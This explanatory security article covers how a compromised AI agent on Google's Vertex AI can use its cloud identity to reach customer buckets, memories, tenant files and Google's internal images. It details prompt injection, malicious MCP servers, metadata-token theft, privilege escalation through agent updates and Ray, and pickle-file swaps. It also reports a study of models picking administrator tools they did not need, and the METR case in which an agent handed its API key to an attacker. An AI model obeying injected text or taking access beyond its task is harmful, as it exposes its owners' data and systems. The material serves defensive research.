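# How one compromised AI agent can open a cloud environment and its software supply chain

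## How an AI agent gets its permissions in a cloud

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Many companies run their agents in a cloud, on computers rented from a provider such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which also rents out storage, databases and other services. An agent needs an account with the right permissions to use those services. The cloud account or role that authorises an agent's actions is called its execution identity.

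An AI agent is compromised when an attacker controls some or all of its instructions, code or credentials. The attacker can then use the agent's account too. How much harm they can do depends largely on that account's permissions, which can let them reach a company's stored files, its other agents, and software that outsiders install, all through one agent.

Google's cloud is the running example here because researchers have examined its agent platform closely. Google now calls the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in its documentation, but researchers writing in early 2026 called it Vertex AI.

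### What a cloud-hosted agent consists of

The language model only takes in and produces text. To open a file, for example, it writes a request that names a tool and fills in the details, and ordinary program code then carries out the request. A tool is a piece of that code or a connection to an outside service. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a study by the security company XM Cyber, found that a tool on Google's platform can contain any Python code.

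The runtime is the environment that executes this code, usually a small isolated machine that the provider starts and stops as demand changes. Some agents also have a code interpreter, a separate environment where the agent runs code it has written itself. The agent's memory consists of a record of each conversation and often a store of longer-lived notes. The platform keeps this memory and the runtime later passes it back to the model, so it may contain much of what users have typed. The last part is the execution identity, which is independent of the model, so a developer could switch models without changing the agent's permissions.

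### One request, from the user to the storage bucket

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers staff questions about sales. It keeps the monthly figures in a storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud. An employee asks which shop sold the most umbrellas in March.

The platform first checks that this employee may use the agent. The runtime then sends the question to the model, along with the developer's instructions and a description of each tool. The model returns a request to call the file-reading tool on the March file, but nothing has accessed the bucket yet.

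The runtime then executes the tool's code, which obtains an access token, a short-lived credential that lets its holder act under an identity, in this case the agent's. The code sends the token and the file's name to the storage service. The service checks that the token is valid, looks up the identity behind it, confirms that this identity may read the file, and returns the contents. The runtime passes them to the model, which writes the answer.

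The storage service checks only whether the agent's identity has permission to read the file. The employee and their question don't affect the result. If the agent requested a payroll file from another bucket, the service would run the same check, whether the employee wanted payroll data or a stranger's e-mail had led the model to request it.

Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of its access-control guide, gives the general rule. A running resource has its own identity, separate from its creator's, and that identity's permissions determine which data the resource can access. In *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a user of Google's developer forum describes a test account that could not open a certain table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but could get the table's full content by asking an AI application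 in the same project. This is one person's report, which Google has not confirmed, but it is what the rule would predict.

Security engineers have long called a privileged program that uses its permissions for someone who lacks them a "confused deputy". An AI agent becomes one if, for example, an intern who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the agent for its contents, and the agent opens the file and shares them.

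Developers can close part of this gap by delegation, in which the user signs in and consents, and the agent then works within the user's own access rights. Google Cloud supports this for outside services such as the task tracker Jira, and Microsoft lets users choose which rights they hand over. The intern's request is then correctly refused. But the permission check still doesn't consider what anyone intended. If a finance director's agent acts on a hostile e-mail while it holds the director's rights, the request passes. Some vendors argue for the opposite arrangement. In Glean, a workplace-search product, an administrator can attach a credential to the agent, which then runs with the same permissions for everyone who uses it. Glean argues for this partly because it gives accurate records of who did what. The drawback is that the intern and the director get the same access through the agent.

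### Roles, and the account an agent runs under

The basic unit of access in Google's cloud is the permission, which covers one operation on one type of resource. For instance, storage.objects.get lets an identity read a stored file. Administrators usually grant permissions in named bundles called roles. They can grant a role on a single resource or on a project, which is a container for a set of a customer's resources. A role granted on a project applies to every resource of the relevant type inside it. Google's identity and access management (IAM) system stores and checks these grants.

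Google supplies ready-made roles, but they "often contain more permissions than you need", according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. Customers can write their own roles instead. In Google's example, an account with a single permission can request predictions from a model but cannot alter the endpoint that serves it. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. For the retailer's agent it would mean read access to the sales bucket and little else. Google applies the rule in a sample system for warranty claims, where the agent that sorts incoming claims and passes work to specialised agents has no access to personal information or financial records.

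Developers who deploy an agent on Google's platform can choose the account it runs under. They can create a service account (an account for a program rather than a person) and give it a few roles. Or they can request an agent identity, a newer kind of account that belongs to a single agent. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still marks agent identity as a preview feature. If developers do neither, the agent runs under a service agent.

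A service agent in Google Cloud is an account that Google creates and manages so that a service can act in a customer's project. It is not an AI agent. Google Cloud creates these accounts outside the customer's project and grants many of them roles automatically. The console's list of accounts and roles omits them unless the administrator ticks a box, so a customer can have an account with roles across the whole project and never notice it.

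Google and outside researchers disagree about how broad these automatic roles are. According to Google Cloud's *Workload Manager service agents*, they contain the minimum permissions a service agent needs to function. Shparaga and Hasson describe them as often broad and project-wide. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report in *Double Agents* that the default account of a Vertex AI agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "minimum" refers to. A default role has to suit any agent that any customer might deploy, and many of those need files from storage, so the minimum for the service can be far more than one agent's task requires. The retailer's agent, for example, needs only one bucket.

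### Why a token works for anyone who holds it

Code on a cloud machine can get that machine's access token by sending a request to an internal address called the metadata service. The address does not respond to requests from outside, such as from a developer's home computer. This is better than writing a password into the tool's code, where everyone who can read the code can see it. Google's standard programming libraries request the token in the background, so many developers never see one.

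The sample reply that Google Cloud publishes has three fields: the token, which is a long string of characters; its remaining lifetime of 3,599 seconds, just under an hour; and its type, "Bearer". A service that receives a bearer token checks that it is genuine and current and looks up the identity it stands for, but does not check who sent it. Unless the customer has set up extra network restrictions, a copy of the token works as well from a laptop on another continent as from the agent's runtime.

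The token's short lifetime limits a thief who has only a copy of it. It does much less against someone who can still run code inside the runtime, because that code can request a new token from the metadata service when the old one expires. The metadata service also does not distinguish between the developer's own tool and malicious code on the same machine.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes tokens that Google ties to a cryptographic certificate in the agent's runtime, so that anyone who tries a stolen copy elsewhere gets an error. Developers have to ask for an agent identity when they create the agent, and they can switch the protection off, though Google strongly discourages this. The certificate doesn't stop an attacker whose code sends requests from within the runtime, because the token is supposed to work there.

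OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service, also limits tokens through scopes, which restrict the services a token may open. A request succeeds only if the identity has the permission and the token's scope covers the service, so a scope cannot add to what the identity may do. Often the scope does not restrict access much. According to Google Cloud's *Using OAuth2 access tokens*, the default scope on Knative serving, a Google hosting service, covers every Google Cloud service that IAM also allows the identity to access, so the identity's roles are the only effective limit.

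Scopes and permissions both limit what a token can access, and researchers have seen each block access that the other allowed. Unit 42 found Vertex AI agents with scopes that extended to Gmail and Google Drive, but missing permissions kept the token out. Shparaga and Hasson obtained a token for an account that had permission to issue tokens for other accounts, but the token's narrow scope blocked their attempt to do so.

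### Who owns what

The retailer wrote the agent and pays for it, but the machines belong to Google, and the agent's parts are in projects with different owners. The retailer owns the consumer project. Google manages the producer project, which hosts the underlying service. Google Cloud's *Managing Tenant Projects* defines a third kind, the tenant project, which Google sets up to hold a single customer's resources. Google Cloud's *Managing Tenancy Units* places tenant projects in the service provider's organisation, so the customer does not own them. On Vertex AI, the agent runs in a tenant project that, according to Unit 42, serves one deployed agent.

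| Project | Owner | What it holds in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer project | The retailer | The sales bucket, the company's other data, and the roles granted on them |
| Tenant project | Google, for this customer | The running agent and the files from its deployment |
| Producer project | Google | The service behind all customers' agents, including the container images it uses |

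A container image is a program packaged with its files, and a service pulls the image from a registry when it starts. Anyone with read access to the provider's images can learn how the service works, and write access would also let them change what runs for other customers.

The service agent is the account that lets the retailer's agent run on Google's side and read data on the retailer's side. An account that works on both sides may have permissions on both. Unit 42 found that the default service agent did, since its token also gave access to some of Google's own restricted images.

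### From one identity to others

A compromised agent can do more than its list of permissions shows. Its reach is everything its identity can read, change or run, directly or through other identities it can use. For example, if a sales agent can read one bucket and call a second agent that places orders with suppliers, it can place orders through the second agent even though none of its own permissions covers orders.

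Attackers commonly extend their access through privilege escalation and lateral movement. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those first held. For example, an employee who is only allowed to update the agent's code could add a tool that fetches the agent's token, then read everything the agent can. Shparaga and Hasson did this on Vertex AI. Lateral movement means going from one compromised system or identity to others, with or without gaining higher permissions. For example, an attacker who controls the sales agent could use a database password found in a file to sign in to the database.

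A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. For example, an attacker adds malicious code to a popular programming library, and every company that installs the new version runs it. An agent whose identity can release software can therefore affect systems outside its owner's cloud.

### Why an agent is a harder case than an ordinary program

Clouds used identities, tokens and overly broad roles before language models existed. Depending on a customer's settings, the default account for virtual machines in Google's cloud could automatically receive the Editor role on the entire project, a role Google Cloud itself calls highly permissive. Google blocks that grant by default only for organisations created after 3 May 2024. Agents also get broad permissions by default. According to Google Cloud, the default service agent on its AI platform has access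 to both BigQuery and storage.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent, because its tasks are open-ended. A nightly backup job reads the same folders and writes to the same place, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. An agent that helps the sales team may need the sales bucket today and the customer database next week, and its developer may be tempted to grant both now. The providers acknowledge that their older accounts fit agents poorly. Microsoft writes that it designed its standard program accounts for static, deterministic workloads. In *What's new in IAM*, Google Cloud presents agent identities as a new type of account, distinct from those of people and ordinary services.

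Agents also act on text that strangers wrote. Attackers have exploited ordinary programs through hostile input for decades, but they need a flaw in the program to do it, and a programmer can usually repair the flaw once someone finds it. An agent that reads customers' emails and decides what to do about them is working as its developer intended when their text influences its next action. Silverfort, which sells identity security and so has an interest in the contrast, slightly overstates it by saying that an attacker typically needs control over a program's code, configuration or inputs to change what an ordinary service account does, whereas changing what an agent does takes the right input.

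## How an agent comes under someone else's control

An attacker can take over an agent through hostile text, a tool that contains malicious code, an employee's permission to update the agent, a flaw in the software that runs the agent, or a control page that the owner left open to the internet. Some of these routes only let the attacker influence which tools the agent uses, while others let them run code in its runtime or give them its token.

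### Influence, code and the token

Suppose the retailer's agent runs under an identity that can read every bucket in the project. An attacker who can influence the agent only through text cannot contact the storage service directly. They need the model to request a tool call, and the runtime carries out only calls to tools the developer supplied. If the file-reading tool opens only files in the sales bucket, this attacker can't get the payroll file, even though the agent's identity could open it. The attacker also needs a way to see the result, such as a tool that sends e-mail, and the model may not follow their instructions.

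An attacker who can run code in the runtime can use the agent's token to open the payroll file without going through the model or the developer's tools. Their code can renew the token for as long as it keeps running. It can also read whatever else is on the machine, such as a database password in a settings file, and copy users' conversations as they pass through.

An attacker with only a copy of the token can usually open the payroll file too, until the token expires, but can't see the runtime's files. Many agents also hold API keys, which are passwords that programs use, for example to access a model provider's paid service. An API key often has no expiry date, so an attacker who steals one can use it until the owner notices the theft and cancels the key.

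An attacker with one kind of control over an agent can often gain another. Someone who can run code in the runtime can take the agent's token directly. Someone who can influence the model can also run code if the agent has a tool that executes whatever the model writes, although the harm then depends on where that code runs and under which identity.

| Way in | What the attacker usually holds at first | What limits them |
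|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Influence over tool calls | The agent's tools, and whether the model follows the text |
| Malicious tool or ready-made agent | Code in the runtime | The permissions of the agent's identity |
| Right to update the agent's code | Code in the runtime | The permissions of the agent's identity |
| Flaw in the agent framework | Code in the runtime, or the token alone | The type of flaw, and the identity's permissions |
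| Exposed dashboard or gateway | Influence over the agents, or stored API keys | What the agents can do and what the keys open |

### The ways in

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text can be in an e-mail, a web page or a problem report, as with the bot that handled problem reports for the coding tool Cline. The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that its agent platform automatically feeds stored memory into future conversations, so text an attacker gets into that memory can affect what the agent does later.

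Malicious tools reach agents through developers who install them in good faith. Many developers connect agents to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and can download ready-made programs called MCP servers that provide tools. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that a criminal group Google tracks as UNC6780 has published copies of MCP servers with malicious code added. If such a server runs inside the agent's runtime, the attacker can get the token. If it runs on a separate machine, it receives only what the agent sends, but it can still return hostile text. A malicious ready-made agent is more dangerous because the developer deploys all of its code under an identity in their own project, so the attacker never needs an account there.

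Shparaga and Hasson took control of an agent on Vertex AI by using the right to update its code. An attacker can get this right by stealing an employee's credentials, and something similar has happened in a real intrusion. Sysdig, a security company, describes an attacker who found working AWS keys in a public storage bucket and then changed the code of an existing function on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. According to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, the keys belonged to a user with limited permissions, but the altered function created administrator keys for another account, all within ten minutes. The attacker then moved across 19 accounts and roles. The function was not an AI agent, but the case is relevant because the function could do things that the user with the right to change it could not. AWS replied that its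 services had worked as designed and blamed the misconfigured bucket.

Agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building and running agents, can have security flaws. Versions of the Langflow framework before 1.3.0 let anyone run code on the server without signing in, according to the news site Columbus Post. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A flaw in another framework, RAGFlow, lets signed-in users run commands on the server. A different type of flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make a server send a request to an address of their choice. If they choose the metadata service and the server passes the reply back, the attacker gets the token without running any code in the runtime.

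Dashboards and gateways are the last route. A dashboard lets an owner instruct and monitor agents from a web browser, so anyone who can open it can instruct them too. A gateway passes requests from a company's agents and other programs to language models, and often stores API keys for several providers. Microsoft (2026) reports that real attacks on AI infrastructure exposed providers' keys, database connection details and the machines themselves. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that in June 2026 the security company Darktrace observed signs of cryptocurrency mining on an AWS machine called LiteLLM-Proxy. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway, and the machine had access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models.

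A gateway's logs can be as useful to an attacker as its keys. In October 2026 the company behind LiteLLM found an unexpected user account in its own gateway, which was open to the internet. The company believes an attacker took engineers' access tokens from the logs, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). It suspects the attacker got in through a recently patched flaw but has not confirmed this.

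### The agent that nobody attacks

An agent can also use more access than its task needs when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models do this in 544 scenarios, such as a request to enrol a student who has already met a course's requirements. Each scenario offered six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones, such as a tool that forces the enrolment through with an administrator's powers. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job alone, so the tested models never needed the broader ones. The tools were simulated and returned prepared replies.

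The first time a model called any ordinary tool, it got a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but the second call worked. The broader tools worked on the first call. Each model had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a failure whenever a model used a broader tool while it still had an ordinary one to try.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, failed most often, at 64.9%, followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

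The test made every ordinary tool fail at first, so these rates don't describe normal use. GPT-5.2, for example, went straight to a broader tool in 5 of the 544 scenarios (about 1%). It turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. The scoring is also strict. A model fails if it uses the administrator's tool after two ordinary tools return errors, though some human staff would do the same. But real services have outages, and an owner who gives an agent an administrator's tool for emergencies may not expect it to use that tool when a connection drops.

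Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce unnecessary access. One such method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% but raised its rate of unnecessary access from 50.4% to 60.7%. A written instruction to prefer the narrower tools reduced unnecessary access, though less so once tools had failed. Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to choose the narrower tools, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Their training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the gain may be smaller on real systems. An agent that has no administrator's tool can't make this mistake.

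### How often attackers actually get in

Research on agent platforms gives little evidence of how likely an attack is, because experimenters often deploy the malicious agent themselves. This is a good way to measure what an agent can reach, but it assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. For example, *AWS Security Digest #256* summarises Unit 42's finding that an agent on Amazon's platform, once compromised, could get at other agents' memory and conversation history.

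Amazon similarly objected that a 2024 test by the security company Permiso ignored good security practice. Permiso had deliberately leaked a key to its own AWS account on the code-sharing site GitHub. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but the people who used the key were real. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that they began trying it within minutes and, some weeks later, sent more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days.

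Thieves now automate credential theft. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr ran decoy servers that held fake AWS credentials. Over six days, six machines on Google's cloud stole 53 of the credentials and tried each one on Bedrock within ten seconds of stealing it.

#### The METR key theft

The fullest account of an attack on someone's agents comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had built a web dashboard for it, largely with AI-written code, that was supposed to require a Google sign-in. A flaw in the dashboard turned off the sign-in check without any warning, and for several days anyone on the internet could open it.

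The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. This took no code, only influence over an agent that could read its own key. The attacker also added their own login credential to the machine, which gave them lasting access. They therefore had all three kinds of control, with an API key in place of a cloud token.

Over three weeks they used the key to consume about $600,000 in free credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of model time and often produce errors, and the key had no spending limit.

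The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. METR and its outside security consultant found no compromise beyond the key. If the same machine had held a cloud identity with broad roles, the attacker could have used that too. METR suspects the attacker found the dashboard by searching lists of newly registered websites for words connected with language models.

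#### Amazon's account of the ARTEX campaigns

On 13 November 2026, CJ Moses published evidence on Amazon's security blog that other thieves were looking for similar openings on a much larger scale. Moses reports that attackers' AI agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy servers between 3 October and 5 November. The requests contained the agents' working memory from attacks on other targets. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which companies have their own systems attacked to find weaknesses.

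The decoys looked like services that give access to language models. An agent sends its memory to the model with its requests, so attackers who used a decoy as their model service would have sent it their own records.

Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the records listed hundreds of targets, including LiteLLM gateways and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. In the largest campaign, the agents searched for exposed applications, took API keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The pooled keys paid for the language models that ran the next searches. In one campaign, the attackers told their agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. The openings were mostly familiar. Columbus Post lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration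 files, known software flaws and attempts to reach metadata services through request forgery.

Amazon saw the requests itself, but it could not verify every theft they described, and it warned that some targets may not have been breached. It has moderate confidence that the attackers were separate groups linked to China. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on the same day. It reported that some intruders went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The alert is weak independent support because, as Cybernews points out, it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

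#### Google's account of the six-hour campaign

In September 2026, Google described a campaign its investigators had traced, in which a single attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to build a group of agents that searched for and collected credentials. The campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours, ITPro reports. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without a person's help, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses. Even so, Riley reports that Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

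In the campaigns Amazon and Google described, the agents belonged to the attackers. These campaigns are evidence that criminals constantly search for exposed gateways and keys, but not that they often take over a company's own agent and use its cloud identity. The attacker in METR's case took over an agent, but used it to get model credits. The intruder in Sysdig's case went from one cloud identity to many others, but started from leaked keys and an ordinary function rather than an agent.

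## From one agent's token to storage and the provider's own systems: Google Vertex AI

Researchers at two security companies took over their own test agents on Google's platform to see what the agent's access token would open. Shparaga and Hasson published their results for XM Cyber on 15 January 2026, and Unit 42 published its study on 31 March. Both teams obtained a token for the service agent, the account Google attaches to an agent when the developer doesn't choose another. Unit 42 went further with the token, into the customer's storage and then into projects that belong to Google.

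### Unit 42's test agent

Unit 42 built its agent with the Agent Development Kit, Google's toolkit for writing agents, and deployed it on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs them. The agent had a tool that queried the metadata service for information about the machine. Any call to the agent triggered this tool, and the agent's reply then contained the access token, the name of the account it belonged to, the project hosting the agent and the machine's OAuth scopes.

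The researchers wrote the malicious tool themselves, so they didn't have to trick the language model or break any software. Their test therefore matches the case of a developer who deploys a ready-made agent from a stranger.

Google creates this service agent once for each customer project, and the agents in the project share it. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, a guide for developers who deploy agents, an owner whose agent needs more access can add roles to the account. Suppose the retailer runs a sales agent and a delivery agent, both on the default account, and gives the account access to customers' addresses for the delivery agent. The sales agent can then access the addresses too, and so can anyone who steals its token.

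### Every bucket in the customer's project

The account's default role let Unit 42 list all the storage buckets in the customer's project, see each bucket's settings, list the files inside and read them. For the retailer, this would cover payroll files, database backups and anything else staff keep in that project's buckets, as well as the sales figures the agent needs. The default role applies to one project, so the account could not open buckets in the retailer's other projects unless someone had granted it access.

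The four storage permissions Unit 42 highlighted only allow reading, so an attacker could use this token to steal the retailer's files but not to change, delete or encrypt them. That is less access than Unit 42 implied when it headed this part of its report "From Agent to Storage Admin" and wrote of compromising an entire cloud environment.

### Google's own container images

While deploying the agent, the researchers noticed the name of a Google-owned image repository (one section of a registry) in the deployment logs. Google refused them access to its repositories when they used ordinary customer accounts, but they could download the images with the stolen token. This showed that Google had not left the repositories open to everyone.

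The images contained the core software of the service that runs the agents, which Google also calls the Reasoning Engine. Unit 42 could also list the contents of the restricted repositories, which revealed many images it hadn't known about.

The account probably had this access because a service has to pull an image before it can start an agent. According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, a November 2024 study of the same platform, Google grants read permission on whole repositories, so an account that needs one image can read every image in the same repository. That would explain the access, but not why the customer's own code, running inside the agent, could get a token for that account.

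The images are Google's software, so an attacker who downloads them learns nothing about the retailer, but has time to study the code for weaknesses without Google noticing. Unit 42 says the list of images could also help an attacker map how Google builds the service and find old or vulnerable versions. Unit 42 doesn't report finding a usable weakness in the images it downloaded.

### Deployment files in the tenant project

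The token also gave access to storage buckets in the tenant project, the Google-owned project where the agent runs. In those buckets, Unit 42 found three files from the agent's deployment: a list of the programming libraries the agent needed, the build instructions for its container image, and the agent's code in packed form.

The build instructions contained the names of internal Google projects and buckets, including one bucket with "restricted" in its name. Unit 42 tried to open that bucket, but the account lacked permission, so the researchers learned nothing about its contents. Unit 42 considers the names themselves sensitive because they could guide a later attack.

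The packed code raised a different concern. Python, the programming language most agents use, has a built-in module called pickle that saves part of a running program to a file and later loads it back. Loading such a file can run code hidden inside it, and Python's documentation warns against opening one from an untrusted source. If an attacker could replace the agent's file with their own version, their code would run when the platform loaded the agent. Someone who already controls the agent would gain persistence, meaning their access could survive a restart, because the agent would load the malicious version again.

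Unit 42 did not test this, saying it fell outside the study. It opened the file in an isolated environment and saw more of Google's source code. An attacker would need permission to write to the tenant project's bucket to replace the file, and Unit 42 reports only reading from the bucket.

#### What a swapped file did in another part of the platform

Unit 42 later showed that a swapped pickle file can run an attacker's code on Vertex AI, though with machine-learning models rather than agents. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) examines how Google's Python library uploaded customers' models. Unless the customer named a bucket, the library put the files in a temporary one, whose name it built from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who guessed the name could create the bucket first. The library checked that the bucket existed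 but not who owned it, so it uploaded the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to swap the file before Google's service agent read it. Hadad used an automatic function that reacted in about 0.8 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran on the machines that serve it and could send out the token of the account used there. The attack needed no access to the customer's project, but it worked only if the customer had not yet used the default bucket in that region and had not named another.

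This is a concrete example of the danger of pickle files on the platform, but it doesn't fill the gap in the agent study. The attack on models worked because the attacker owned the bucket, whereas Google owns the bucket that holds the agent's packed code.

Google has fixed the flaw in the library. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 disclosed it on 5 March, that Google added a random part to the bucket's name on 31 March, and that version 1.148.0 of the library, released on 15 April, also checks the bucket's owner. But Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* advise customers to install 1.165.1 or later. The faulty code runs on customers' own machines, so an old copy in a notebook or automated job stays vulnerable until someone updates it.

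### Why the token named Gmail and Drive but couldn't open them

The scopes on Unit 42's test agent included Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Analytics and YouTube as well as cloud storage. Google set these scopes by default, and customers couldn't edit them.

The token still couldn't open Gmail or Drive, because by default the service agent has no permissions in Google Workspace, Google's suite of office services. Unit 42 calls this an effective security boundary.

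Its objection is that the default scopes had already removed one of two barriers to Drive access. Suppose an employee at the retailer shares a Drive folder with the agent's account so that the agent can look up a price list. If the token had a narrow scope, someone would also have to widen that scope before the token could open the folder, and might then notice what else the wider scope would open. With the default scopes, sharing the folder is enough, and a thief who has the token can open the folder too.

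Unit 42 also writes that broad scopes can effectively bypass least privilege, which overstates the danger, since a scope adds no permissions.

### How little access XM Cyber needed to begin

Unit 42 started with an agent it had deployed itself. Shparaga and Hasson asked how few permissions someone inside a company's project would need to reach the same account. They found two ways, one through the agent service and one through a service for large computing jobs.

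#### Updating an existing agent

In the agent service, the researchers needed only permission to update an existing agent. They added code to an agent's ordinary currency-conversion tool. When someone next used the tool, who could be a legitimate user, the code ran and gave the researchers remote control of the machine. From there, they requested the service agent's token.

Deploying an agent this way normally involves placing its code in a storage bucket first. Shparaga and Hasson found that a public bucket in any account would work, so an attacker could keep the malicious code in their own bucket and needed no access to the victim's storage.

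Shparaga and Hasson's list of the account's permissions includes the four storage permissions Unit 42 found, as well as access to the platform's conversations and stored memories. They describe this as a way to read all chat sessions, which may contain whatever employees or customers typed. The account also held every permission for memories and could update sessions, so an attacker could probably change what an agent remembers as well as copy it. They don't report trying this.

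#### From a Viewer role to root on a Ray cluster

Ray is a programming library that spreads a large computation over many machines. Google offers it as a service, Ray on Vertex AI, in which one machine, the head node, coordinates the others. Google automatically attaches an account called the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node.

Shparaga and Hasson found that someone with only the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only, could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to a command line on the head node. The command line had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. From there, that person could get the Custom Code Service Agent's token from the metadata service and use it to read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery tables. This required only permission to list these clusters and permission to view their details, and the Viewer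 role includes both.

This token's narrow scope stopped the researchers from issuing tokens for other accounts or signing data in those accounts' names. The account's role allows both, so the limit depends on Google keeping the scope narrow.

The Ray path could do more damage to the customer's own data than the agent path, even though it started with a weaker role. An attacker on the agent path could read the retailer's sales files, while one on the Ray path could also overwrite them and change the figures in the database behind the company's reports.

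### What Unit 42 had found in 2024

Part of this was already known from Unit 42's November 2024 ModeLeak study, which described two ways to gain access through Vertex AI's services for training and running models.

One method used custom jobs, which run a customer's own code on the platform, for example to tune a model. Anyone with permission to create these jobs could run any code under the Custom Code Service Agent, the account that Shparaga and Hasson later reached through Ray. That account could create, read, change and delete files in every bucket in the project and open every BigQuery table. Unit 42 also used the account to download images from Google's internal repositories, though it couldn't tell how much Google had exposed.

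The other way began with a poisoned model. In Unit 42's scenario, an attacker uploads the model to a public collection, and a data scientist unknowingly deploys it. Its code then runs in a tenant project under a read-only account. The researchers tried to create, change or delete resources there and failed, but they could list what was running. They also downloaded the container images of all the models that other teams had deployed from the same customer project.

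They also copied the adapters of the customer's tuned language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights that a company adds to a model by training it on the company's own data. Google's console greyed out the export button for these models, so the attacker's code could copy something the owner couldn't download there.

Google fixed both problems before Unit 42 published its study. Unit 42 doesn't describe the fixes in detail and says only that they address "these specific issues". Later findings are consistent with the fixes being narrow. In 2026, researchers again obtained the Custom Code Service Agent's token through a different service, and again downloaded Google's restricted images through a different account.

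| Study | What the attacker starts with | Identity gained | Access shown | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2024: custom job | Permission to create custom jobs | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and change all buckets, open all BigQuery tables, download internal Google images | Fixed |
| Unit 42, 2024: poisoned model | A victim who deploys the model | A read-only account in the tenant project | Copy all deployed models and adapters | Fixed |
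| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026: agent update | Permission to update an agent | Default service agent | Read all buckets, conversations and memories | "Working as intended" |
| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026: Ray | The Viewer role | Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write storage and BigQuery | "Working as intended" |
| Unit 42, March 2026: test agent | A malicious agent already deployed | Default service agent | Read all buckets, some tenant-project files and restricted Google images | New documentation and advice |
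| Hadad, June 2026: model upload | The victim's project ID | The account that serves the model | Run code where Google serves the model | Fixed |

### Is it a flaw?

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that its services were working as intended, and passed their report to the product team to decide whether a fix was needed. They give little of Google's reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for its position. Anyone who can change a program's code can make the program do anything its account allows. This is true of any cloud service that runs customers' code, and Amazon gave a similar reply about the altered Lambda function in the intrusion that Sysdig described. On this view, the permission to update an agent is powerful, and administrators should grant it only to people they would trust with everything the agent can access.

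Google's own rules for other accounts weaken that case. To deploy an agent under a custom service account, a developer must first hold the Service Account User role on that account, which means someone at the company has approved the developer's use of it. Shparaga and Hasson list only the update permission as the starting point for taking over the default service agent. If they are right, Google requires this extra approval for accounts the customer creates but not for the one Google creates, even though Google's account can read every bucket in the project.

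The Ray path is harder to defend. An administrator who gives a colleague a role called Viewer expects them to view resources, not to gain root access to a machine and be able to overwrite company data with a token found there. Even a customer who had read the role's list of permissions would have seen only the rights to list and view a type of resource.

Google has treated other findings on the platform as flaws. It fixed the model-upload problem, and in July 2026 it fixed a server-side request forgery flaw in web applications that its Agent Studio had generated. Customers had to regenerate and redeploy those applications. Google may treat an attack differently when the customer has already granted the attacker a permission, as in XM Cyber's attack. The upload attack required no access to the customer's project. But this wouldn't explain why Google fixed the 2024 custom-job problem, which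 also began with a permission the customer had granted.

Google responded more cooperatively to Unit 42 than to XM Cyber. It rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, granting it only the permissions the agent needs. This protects against an attacker reading every bucket, because a token for the new account gives access only to what the customer has granted.

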